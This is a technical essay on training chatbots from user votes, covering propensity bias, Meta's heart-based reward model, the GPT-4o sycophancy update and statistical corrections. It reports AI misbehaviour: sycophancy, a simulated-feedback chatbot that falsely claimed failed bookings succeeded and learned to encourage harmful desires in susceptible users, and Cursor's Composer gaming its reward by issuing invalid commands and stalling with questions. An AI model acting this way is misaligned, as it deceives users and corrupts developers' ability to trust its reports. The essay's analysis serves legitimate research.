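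Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative gave mixed results. Liu, Zhang and Choi used a method that makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely. After training on LMSYS feedback, one small model's score on a set of demanding user requests fell from 26.0 to 21.3, and another's barely changed, from −19.0 to −18.8. Training the second model to imitate a stronger chatbot's answers to random conversations raised its score to 49.0. Part of the noise came from the labels. The language model that identified feedback in the logs found only 36% of the feedback the researchers had marked by hand in test conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

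In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the feedback is better than such results imply and that automated judges undervalue it. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult prompts and asked two models to improve the answers, with or without a simulated user comment explaining how to fix the error. They also ran the comparison on 1,000 cases of real feedback.

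| Data and model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, Qwen3 8B | 43% | 78% |
| Real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real feedback, Qwen3 8B | 26% | 53% |

They then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. With inserted errors, it chose the corrected answer in 55% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3 8B. With real feedback, the figures were 34% and 54%. Some of the remaining verdicts may have been ties rather than wrong choices. The figures for real feedback are also less certain, because human annotators agreed only weakly with the automated check of whether an answer had fixed the problem. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was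 0.24 for real feedback and 0.81 for inserted errors.

These results are the best argument for learning from real users. If a model cannot detect an error until a user points it out, labels from a similar model will tend to miss it too. Paid annotators would not easily supply the missing labels. The researchers did not have people check the pairwise verdicts because a small trial had shown that the answers were too long and the topics too specialised. But most of the benefit came from the content of the comments. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised the repair rate by 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 points for Qwen3 8B, about a third of the gain from a full explanation. An upvote gives even less information, since it does not indicate any error.

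Neither study separates whether users liked an answer from whether they voted on it. Liu, Zhang and Choi did not measure what users who gave no feedback thought of the answers they received. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed praise from the real data, and in the simulated half every flawed answer received a comment, so nobody chose whether to comment.

### Thumbs on risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A language model flagged conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, adopt Claude's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make personal decisions for them. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that others are persecuting them and writing a user's every message to a romantic partner. For all three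 kinds of risk, the flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation, and the pattern held across subject areas.

The share of thumbs-up among ratings mixes liking with voting, but less badly than a count of upvotes does. With d(x) now the chance that a dissatisfied user presses thumbs-down, the odds of a thumbs-up among rated conversations are

[η/(1 − η)]·(e/d).

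If users are simply more willing to rate emotional conversations, e and d rise together and their ratio does not change. The share of positive ratings can mislead when one changes relative to the other. Suppose users like 80% of both ordinary and emotional conversations. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate ordinary conversations, 80% of those ratings will be positive. If satisfied users are twice as likely as dissatisfied ones to rate emotional conversations, perhaps because people who feel understood are reluctant to complain, 89% of those ratings will be positive. The higher share for flagged conversations could therefore reflect more liking, fewer complaints from unhappy users, or both.

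We cannot distinguish these explanations using the study's data, which include no opinions from users who did not rate. Sharma and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that users sometimes prefer such conversations in the short term. They also note that the ratings apply to whole conversations, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky reply. One possible reason they give for the rise in flagged conversations over the year is that the people giving feedback had become a more vulnerable group. If the text does not fully reveal that vulnerability, labelling may not be ignorable.

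Even a reward model that recovered η(x), the measure of liking, perfectly would reward responses that convinced users of something false. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs had an above-average share of thumbs-up, while those in which users had acted on the chatbot's words, often with regret, had a share well below average. Users can penalise harm they have noticed, but someone who believes a false story has no reason to mark it down.

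A reward model trained for a broader set of aims may do somewhat better than the raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that tended to draw out risky responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had the reward model choose the best. Its choices were about as likely to be risky as the average response. The experiment did not include a reward model fitted only to thumbs ratings, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the source of the labels.

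## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Training a policy with a reward model changes which responses users see. If a difference in voting habits has biased the reward estimated from logged votes, this training can also change how the chatbot behaves.

### How training magnifies a voting habit

Training usually maximizes the average score minus β times a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the starting policy gives response x to a prompt with probability p₀(x), the policy that best meets this objective gives it with probability proportional to

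p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the score. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and a larger shift.

Suppose the plain correct answer (A) and the warm farewell (B) are equally likely replies to a prompt, and the score is the logarithm of the upvote rate. After training, the odds of B against A are

[p₀(B)/p₀(A)] · [η(B)/η(A)]^(1/β) · [e(B)/e(A)]^(1/β).

Setting β = 0.5 squares the last two ratios. B's lower liking rate multiplies its odds by 0.25, and its higher propensity multiplies them by 25. The odds become 6.25 to 1, so B's share of responses rises from 50% to 86%.

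| Score used in training | β | Share of B | Change in upvotes | Responses that users like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | 50% | | 60% |
| Log upvote rate | 1 | 71% | +18% | 51% |
| Log upvote rate | 0.5 | 86% | +31% | 46% |
| Log upvote rate | 0.25 | 98% | +41% | 41% |
| Log liking rate | 0.5 | 20% | −26% | 72% |

The last row shows the policy the developer would get from a perfect measure of liking. It pleases the most users but collects the fewest upvotes, so a developer who compared the five policies by upvotes would rank it last.

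A theorem in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, covers the general case. For any property g of a response, such as its liking rate or whether it contains a farewell, training changes the average of g by

Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

with both the covariance and the average taken over the starting policy's responses. (They write 1/β where this formula has β.) When r is the logarithm of the upvote rate, exp(r/β) is s^(1/β), which always rises with s. Its covariance with s is therefore never negative, and upvotes can't fall as long as users keep voting as before. The liking rate has no such guarantee. In the example with β = 0.5, its covariance with s² is negative, and the formula gives the fall of 14 points from 60% to 46%. A rise in votes after training on votes is thus what we should expect whether or not users are better off.

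Some developers instead sample several responses, keep the one with the highest score, and train the policy to imitate it. This can shift the policy just as far. If the reward model scores B above A and the developer samples four responses, the chosen one is B unless all four are A. That happens one time in 16, so B makes up 94% of the chosen responses.

### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly on hearts from users of Meta AI, who can press and hold a message to leave one. About 0.1% of messages receive a heart. The team built a dataset of a million examples, labelling a message 1 if it had a heart and 0 otherwise, and oversampled messages with hearts so that they made up 10% of the total. This multiplies every message's predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so the ranking of messages stays the same. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters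 to predict the label from the message and up to ten earlier turns.

The resulting reward model, which the team calls P[Love], predicts hearts well. On 5,000 later conversations its AUC was 0.85, meaning that a message with a heart outscored one without in 85% of random pairs. The team also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly on hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which the team had measured in live tests of those versions.

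They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a combination of P[Love] and two reward models based on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and gave P[Love] a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the three resulting chatbots, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline (0) | Moderate (0.1) | Aggressive (0.3) |
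|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two increases in hearts run from about 1% to 19% and from 19% to 37%. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were independent. But they assigned users to versions, rather than individual prompts, and one enthusiastic user may leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

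The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, while response length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version replied with a goodbye each time. In another, a user sent a greeting and got the reply that it had been nice chatting.

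P[Love] also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request. Han and colleagues tried to remove the examples that caused this from the training data with a safety classifier, but it helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. The low scores probably reflect both factors in the upvote rate, since someone who wanted forbidden information dislikes the refusal, and someone who thinks the refusal reasonable still has little reason to send a heart.

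### Did users like the new responses more?

The correlation of 0.95 shows that the reward model can predict votes, but it doesn't show that the model can predict whether users like a response. Suppose a developer tests ten chatbots that mix A and B in different proportions. Every extra farewell adds votes and lowers the share of responses that users like. If the model predicted votes accurately, its average score for each chatbot would have a correlation of 1 with the upvote rate and −1 with the liking rate.

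The live test is stronger evidence because Han and colleagues assigned users at random, so the change in training very likely caused the rise in hearts. It shows that the product of liking and propensity rose by about 28% in the aggressive version. A liking rate can't exceed 1, so if users already liked more than 78% of the baseline's messages, their propensity to leave hearts must have risen too. If they liked fewer, liking could have risen a lot, stayed the same, or fallen.

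Han and colleagues found that users often leave a heart to end a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. This suggests a difference in users' propensity to react, since the end of a conversation is a natural time to do so, and a user who is about to ask another question may not bother, however good the last answer was. But users may also like these messages more, because conversations that end with a friendly goodbye may have gone better than those that users abandon.

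Goodbyes can't explain much of the total increase. If messages with "bye" get twice the average number of hearts, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the heart rate. The other 26 points must come from something else, such as the warmer tone, which many users may have enjoyed. Some of the increase could also come from the study dividing hearts by the number of messages. If conversations shrink from five messages to four and the chance of a heart at the end stays the same, the heart rate rises by 25% without any additional hearts.

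Helpfulness fell, by 16% in the aggressive version, which suggests that the warmth made the responses less useful. However, the helpfulness scores come from a model of annotators' judgements, and Han and colleagues turned to hearts because they doubt that annotators following written guidelines represent ordinary users. If users care more about warmth than annotators do, they could like responses more often even though the helpfulness scores are lower.

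They give three reasons for using hearts: hearts are plentiful at Meta's scale, easy to interpret, and correlated with whether people return. In a regression controlling for first-day usage, users whose share of hearted messages was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For the same difference in share, the odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

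This is a reasonable argument for choosing hearts over thumbs-up, but it compares users, whereas a reward model has to compare responses. Friendly people may both leave hearts and return more often, in which case writing messages that attract hearts would not bring anybody back. A better test would be whether more people returned in the groups whose chatbots had been trained on hearts.

P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones, even though some of the hearts in its training data went to factual answers that users thought correct. Han and colleagues consider it useful mainly for tone, and warn that developers who used it alone to decide on releases would give too much weight to positivity.

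They also tested whether it matters that hearts come from separate conversations rather than from comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. Using a public set of comparisons, they kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the full pairs. This result is encouraging about the loss of pairing, but the experiment did not test the effect of missing votes, because every answer had a label and about half of the labels were negative.

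### A later project at Meta

Another Meta team later decided against using such models as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained its main reward model on annotators' comparisons. It also trained models to predict several user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and labelled the absence of a signal as zero.

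The models for thumbs-up and for continuing mostly ranked the versions the same way as the annotators' reward model. But Nie and colleagues judged user-signal models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

- Users often leave no thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and react only to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
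- The ratio of positive to negative labels varies greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can predict labels by recognising the activity.
- The model relies too much on how satisfied the user seemed earlier in the conversation.

The first two biases affect comparisons between replies to the same prompt, so they can directly change what the policy writes. For example, a clarifying question may be the best reply available and still have a very low propensity. The other two biases come mainly from the prompt and the history, so in principle they cancel when training compares replies to the same prompt. However, they make it easy for a reward model to predict votes without learning much about the replies.

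Nie and colleagues ended up using the thumbs-up and continuation models only as additional scores when choosing example responses for the policy to imitate. The two signals may partly offset each other, because a goodbye makes a heart or thumbs-up more likely but should make another message from the user less likely. Continuing to chat is also ambiguous, since users write again when an answer was wrong.

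The team cites a failed release as another reason for caution. Its twelfth version beat the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model for user traffic, but in only 43.7% according to the reward model for internal traffic. With live users, one measure of engagement stayed flat and another fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. These reward models learned from annotators, so the failure is evidence that a policy can exploit errors in a reward model, not that votes in particular mislead.

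One experiment suggests another possible cause of Meta AI's goodbyes. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before scoring them, so that emojis could not raise the reward, but the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A chatbot that has said "bye" once may repeat it for the same reason, even if only the first goodbye raises the reward.

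### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of a chatbot trained partly on user ratings is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to limit the effect and began restoring the previous version the next day.

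OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account on May 2, it said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

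The tests before release did not prevent the failure. The model did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a trial with a small share of users gave favourable results. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A trial that relies on the same kind of feedback as the training can easily miss the same faults, just as the shift from A to B would pass a test based on upvotes.

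This case is only partly relevant to positive-only feedback, because the ratings included thumbs-down, OpenAI made several changes at once, and it has not published an experiment that separates their effects. The ratings may also have been a fairly accurate measure of what users liked. If people enjoy flattery when they read it, a reward model perfectly corrected for voting habits would still reward it. The update suggests that recording dislikes is not enough to prevent sycophancy.

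### Why agreement grows under training

Shapira and colleagues studied how people's preference for agreement affects a chatbot trained on their judgements. Their covariance formula implies that training makes the chatbot more sycophantic if the average of exp(r/β) is higher for responses that agree with the user than for responses that correct them, where r is the reward score and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When β is large, this reduces to comparing average scores. When β is small, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can make the chatbot more sycophantic, even if corrections score higher on average.

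They tested the prediction with factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Sampling more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Because corrections scored higher on most questions, an average over all of them could have hidden the questions on which agreement scored higher.

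These were ordinary reward models, so the result does not depend on users choosing whether to vote. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is greater when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. This applies directly to votes, since users vote on answers to their own prompts, whereas an independent annotator shares the user's misconception only some of the time. They have not tested this, but if it is correct, user votes carry a stronger preference for agreement than annotators' comparisons do, even if propensity is the same for every answer.

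They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every response that shows the unwanted behaviour, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the behaviour more common. If we treat farewells as the unwanted behaviour in the A and B example, the penalty is 0.92, equal to B's lead in log upvote rate, and B's share stays at 50%. That is much better than the 86% it reaches without the penalty, but training on the true liking rate would have reduced it to 20%. The developer must also know in advance which behaviour is a problem, and have a detector that the policy can't learn to evade. If users liked farewells more than plain answers, the penalty would block a real improvement.

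### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users approve of harmful responses. They trained a safety-tuned 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to these users, and training then made well-rated behaviour more likely and badly rated behaviour less likely. The updated chatbot started the next round.

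The chatbot learned a new behaviour within a few rounds in each of four settings. When users described a harmful desire, such as a wish to take drugs, and approved of encouragement, it learned to encourage the desire. When they asked it to book a trip and the booking tool failed without their seeing it, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When they asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. When they asked political questions that revealed their opinions, it learned to agree with extreme views.

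In the booking setting, the simulated users reported their satisfaction accurately. They liked the response because they believed the booking had gone through, so a correction for voting habits could not help.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the first setting susceptible to harmful encouragement and described the others as independent people who disapproved of it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

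The formula for the policy shift explains why such a small group can have this effect. The policy chooses among responses to a particular prompt, so if the prompt reveals what sort of person wrote it, the approval of similar people determines which response becomes more likely. The approval of the other 98% of users doesn't offset this, because they write different prompts. A detailed transcript therefore makes ignorable labelling more plausible, but it also helps the policy tailor responses to people who approve of the wrong things.

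Common safeguards had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data, even as 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harmful encouragement, although it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored no differently from the original on those tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from making the trip instead.

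The study's main weakness is that its authors designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour, so it cannot show how many real users do. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough. This is plausible for the encouragement of harmful desires, where they tested it, but less certain in the other settings, where all the simulated users were susceptible. Real votes are also sparser than the simulated ones. If susceptible people made up 2% of users and each left a heart on one message in a thousand, a reward model might have too few examples to learn their preferences.

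### Why old propensities stop working

Even if a developer managed to measure the labelling propensity for every kind of response in the old log, the correction might work at first and then fail, because training selects the responses for which it is wrong.

Suppose one farewell in ten asks the user to tap the heart, which raises its propensity to 0.2, while other farewells have a propensity of about 0.033. The average is still 0.05, and users like 40% of each type. The developer has measured only the average, so the reward model divides every farewell's upvote rate by 0.05. This gives an estimated liking rate of 0.27 for ordinary farewells and 1.6 for those with a request, compared with 0.8 for plain answers. The table shows the effect of two rounds of training with the logarithms of these estimates as the reward and β = 0.5, where the second round starts from the result of the first.

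| | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 50% | 67% | 38% |
| Ordinary farewells | 45% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Farewells that request a heart | 5% | 27% | 61% |
| Average propensity of farewells | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Responses that users like | 60% | 67% | 55% |

The first round helps users, because the correction removes most of the ordinary farewells and cuts the total share of farewells from 50% to about 33%. But farewells that request a heart become more common, so the average propensity of farewells more than triples, and the developer's figure of 0.05 is now far too low. The second round makes the chatbot worse than it was at the start. Users' voting habits haven't changed, but the developer applied an average measured over the original mix of farewells to a different mix.

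To solve this problem, the developer would need to measure the propensity again after each round, because new votes alone would update only the upvote rates.

Voting habits can also change. If users left hearts on goodbyes because they were ending the conversation, a goodbye in the middle of one won't attract hearts at the old rate. A compliment may please people less when every message contains one. The people who vote may change too. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new releases of Claude may have changed who used the chatbot, who left feedback and how they behaved. They add that as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes become rarer and other conversations make up more of the feedback.

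The evidence that reward models lose accuracy as chatbots change is stronger than the evidence about propensities. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on comparisons up to September 2024, chose the annotators' preferred response in 72.5% of pairs from that month but in 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. On comparisons from live conversations between annotators and the chatbot, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding the newer comparisons to the training data restored the accuracy. Annotators had to judge every pair, so none of this decline came from a change in who chose to vote. The batches may also have differed in topics and characters, so changes to the chatbot were not necessarily the only cause.

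In a separate live test, Nie and colleagues trained the same model with prompts from conversations with either the latest version or earlier ones. The recent prompts led to 10.6% more engagement per active user.

Meta's heart study provides a small test of whether a reward model still predicts votes accurately after a chatbot is trained on its scores. The average P[Love] score rose by 18% in the moderate version and 33% in the aggressive one, while hearts rose by only 9.7% and 28%. We would expect this gap if the policy had partly exploited errors in the reward model. But both predicted increases lie within the confidence intervals for hearts, and the scores are only roughly comparable with real rates because the training data oversampled hearts.

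A policy can also affect whether its responses get a label. Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI assistant, trains its Composer model on signals from live use. At first, the company discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made.

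The direction of this incentive depends on how the developer treats missing labels. Cursor left unlabelled attempts out of the training data, so Composer gained by avoiding labels on attempts that were likely to fail. Meta's heart model counts a missing label as zero, so its chatbot gains by attracting labels. In both cases the probability of a label (the propensity) depends on the policy's own behaviour, so a value measured before training becomes outdated as training changes the policy.

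## Extra data that separates liking from voting

A developer can survey users to learn how many satisfied ones stay silent. The simplest design picks exchanges at random, whether or not the user voted, and asks each user if they liked the response. The share who say yes estimates the liking rate η(x). Dividing the upvote rate by this share gives the labelling propensity e(x), which the developer can use to reweight the whole log. The design assumes that users answer truthfully and that the question does not change their opinion.

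### An audit of A and B

Suppose the developer asks for 400 ratings of plain correct answers (A) and 400 of warm farewells (B), and everyone replies. At the original liking rates of 0.8 and 0.4, about 320 users will say they like A and 160 will say they like B. The standard errors are

SE(A) = √(0.8·0.2/400) = 0.020 and SE(B) = √(0.4·0.6/400) = 0.024.

The difference of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.032 and a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.46. The reversed reading of the votes, in which users like 20% of A and 80% of B, fits a million vote records perfectly, but it predicts 80 likes for A and 320 for B among the audit's 800 answers. The actual counts are 30 and 20 standard errors away from those predictions, so the audit rules out the reversed reading.

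The audit also measures the propensities well, at 0.0100 ± 0.0003 for A and 0.050 ± 0.003 for B. These are averages over each kind, so if some farewells ask for a heart, those need a separate audit. Close comparisons require many more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between liking rates of 0.55 and 0.50, the developer needs about 1,560 answers for each kind. An audit can therefore compare broad kinds of response, but it can't rank every pair of candidate responses. The developer also has to repeat the audit as training changes the policy.

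### When people refuse to answer

If only a share r of users answer, and a share p of those say they like the response, the liking rate could be anywhere in the range

r·p ≤ η ≤ r·p + (1 − r).

The lower limit assumes that everyone who refused to answer disliked the response, and the upper limit assumes that they all liked it. The table ignores sampling error and assumes that 80% of those who answer about A like it and that 40% of those who answer about B like it.

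| Share who answer | Range for η(A) | Range for η(B) | Must A be better? | Does the reversed reading still fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes | no |
| 80% | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.32 to 0.52 | yes | no |
| 60% | 0.48 to 0.88 | 0.24 to 0.64 | no | no |
| 25% | 0.20 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.85 | no | yes |

The ranges overlap once fewer than 71% of users answer. Voluntary surveys often have far lower response rates. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports that an emailed survey of researchers had a response rate of 1.9% without incentives or reminders and about 4.5% with incentives and two reminders. At 4.5%, each range would be 0.955 wide. A one-tap question inside a chat may well have a higher response rate than an emailed survey, but probably not 100%.

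Two-phase sampling deals with refusals by following up a random subset of the people who did not answer. Chaudhary, Prajapati and Singh (2014), in *Two-phase sampling in estimation of population mean in the presence of non-response*, credit the general idea to Neyman in 1938. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) applies it to health records, where researchers might telephone some of the patients with missing outcomes or read their charts by hand. With p₁ as the liking rate among people who answered at first and p₂ as the rate in the follow-up, the estimate is

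η = r·p₁ + (1 − r)·p₂.

Suppose the developer asks 400 users about A, 240 answer, and 90% of those like it. The developer then picks 40 of the other 160 at random, persuades all of them to answer, and finds that 65% like it. The estimated share of users who like A is 0.6·0.90 + 0.4·0.65 = 0.80, whereas the first answers alone give 0.90. The standard error is 0.033, compared with 0.020 if all 400 had answered, because 40 people represent 160.

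This works only if nearly everyone in the follow-up answers. *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (2021) points out that some people refuse the second request too, and that their refusal may again depend on the answer they would have given. Paying people to answer helps, but *Causal analysis of ordinal treatments and binary outcomes under truncation by death* (2015) notes that people who take part for an incentive may fill in a survey less carefully, and that few studies separate them from people who would have taken part anyway.

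*Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2025) tests a correction for repeated refusal in a case where the true answer is known. A postal survey asked Americans whether they had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Of the 3,892 people in the analysis, 1,312 answered the first invitation, 495 the second, and 2,085 never answered.

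| Method | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 86.2% |
| Adjusting for recorded features such as age and education | 80.6% |
| Treating people who never answered like those who answered second | 84.2% |
| Assuming that voting had the same effect on both responses | 66.5% |
| Official figure | 66.4% |

The successful method assumes that having voted multiplies a person's odds of answering by the same factor at each invitation. For a yes-or-no question with no other features, the four unknowns are the turnout, the factor, and the baseline chances of answering the first and second invitations. The survey also provides four numbers, the shares of people who answered the first or second invitation and had or had not voted. A developer who asked chatbot users twice could use the same calculation, with liking in place of voting.

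The close match with the official figure was partly luck, since the 95% interval runs from 55% to 78% and other versions of the estimate ranged from 61% to 73%. The assumption also cannot be tested from the survey itself. The failures of the second and third methods are still instructive. Adjusting for recorded features removed less than a third of the error, and people who answered late were a poor guide to people who never answered.

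### Random swaps in search results

Search engines have studied a similar problem for longer. A user clicks on a result only after noticing it, so researchers often model the click rate as

P(click) = p_k·r(x),

where p_k is the probability that a user examines the result at rank k, and r(x) is the probability that the result is relevant. These play the roles of the labelling propensity and the liking rate.

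Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, separate the two by sometimes swapping the top result with one at a randomly chosen rank. The swap changes the document's position but not its relevance, so relevance cancels from the ratio of click rates:

(click rate at rank k) / (click rate at rank 1) = p_k/p_1.

Relative propensities are enough for ranking. Joachims and colleagues swapped results on a live search engine for scientific articles for seven days to estimate the propensities, then weighted ordinary clicks by the inverse of those estimates. In a live comparison, the ranker trained on weighted clicks beat the one trained on unweighted clicks on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

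Deliberate swaps sometimes give users a worse result at the top. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by using tests that companies already run, in which different users get different rankings, so the same document appears at different ranks. On Google Drive's search, the resulting estimates were close to those from deliberate swaps. An alternative that estimated relevance and examination jointly from the same clicks was substantially off. ImplicitRM also estimates its two factors jointly, without any randomised variation.

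*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that clicks determine relevance, up to a common scale factor, if and only if the positions form one connected network, where two positions are linked if the same document has appeared at both. For a common type of click model, *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that similar documents can replace identical ones if the relevance model changes smoothly with the features. The paper warns that documents are less likely to be similar when the model uses many features, which is a concern for a reward model that reads whole conversations. If the relevance model has the wrong functional form, the estimates stay biased, and data from a ranking that consistently favours certain documents can make the bias worse.

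The swap works because moving a document doesn't change its relevance. The parallel holds for influences that a developer can change without changing the response, such as the size of the vote button. It fails for A and B because the farewell is part of the response. A developer could attach farewells to randomly chosen plain answers and measure the change in upvotes, but the farewell might change how many users like the answer as well as how many vote.

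### Varying the vote button

Suppose the developer randomly shows some users a more prominent vote button. If prominence z does not affect liking, the upvote rate is

s_z(x) = η(x)·e_z(x),

and comparing the two groups gives the ratio of their propensities. That ratio alone doesn't reveal η. If the prominent button triples the propensity for both kinds of response, the upvote rates become 0.024 for A and 0.060 for B. B still has 2.5 times as many votes, and the reversed reading still fits.

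A much stronger prompt to vote can help, because the upvote rate approaches the liking rate as the propensity approaches 1. Suppose a prompt that covers part of the screen raises the propensity to 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. The upvote rates are then 0.40 and 0.28. Since a liking rate can't be lower than an upvote rate, users must like at least 40% of A, which rules out the reversed reading. This does not prove that A is better, because upvotes set no upper limit on how many users like B.

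*Money, Time, and Grant Design* used its random incentives and reminders to supply the variation that a standard correction for selective participation needs. Such corrections typically also assume a particular statistical form for the link between hidden opinions and participation. With chatbot votes, the correction would depend mostly on this assumption, because the shape of a propensity curve provides very little information when votes are rare.

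The button is an instrument, like those Dev and colleagues used in their study of Stack Exchange. Randomisation ensures that it shares no causes with liking, and the developer can check that it changes the number of votes. But the developer still has to argue that it does not change liking. A prompt that annoys 10% of the users who would have liked A lowers η(A) from 0.8 to 0.72, so the experiment measures the wrong quantity. Showing the prompt only after people have finished reading would reduce this risk.

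An instrument could also be a feature that affects liking but not voting. Chen and Shao (2025), in *Instrument, Variable and Model Selection with Nonignorable Nonresponse*, note that researchers often aren't given such a feature, and propose a method for finding one among the recorded features. This is difficult for chatbots because, as noted earlier, anything users notice in a response may affect both liking and voting.

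Prominence can also attract votes from users who did not like the response. Search has an equivalent, called trust bias, in which people click on highly ranked results because they trust the engine. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, prove that no set of inverse-propensity weights can correct for it in general. With f again as the chance that a user who dislikes a response upvotes it, the right correction subtracts before it divides:

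η = (s − f)/(e − f).

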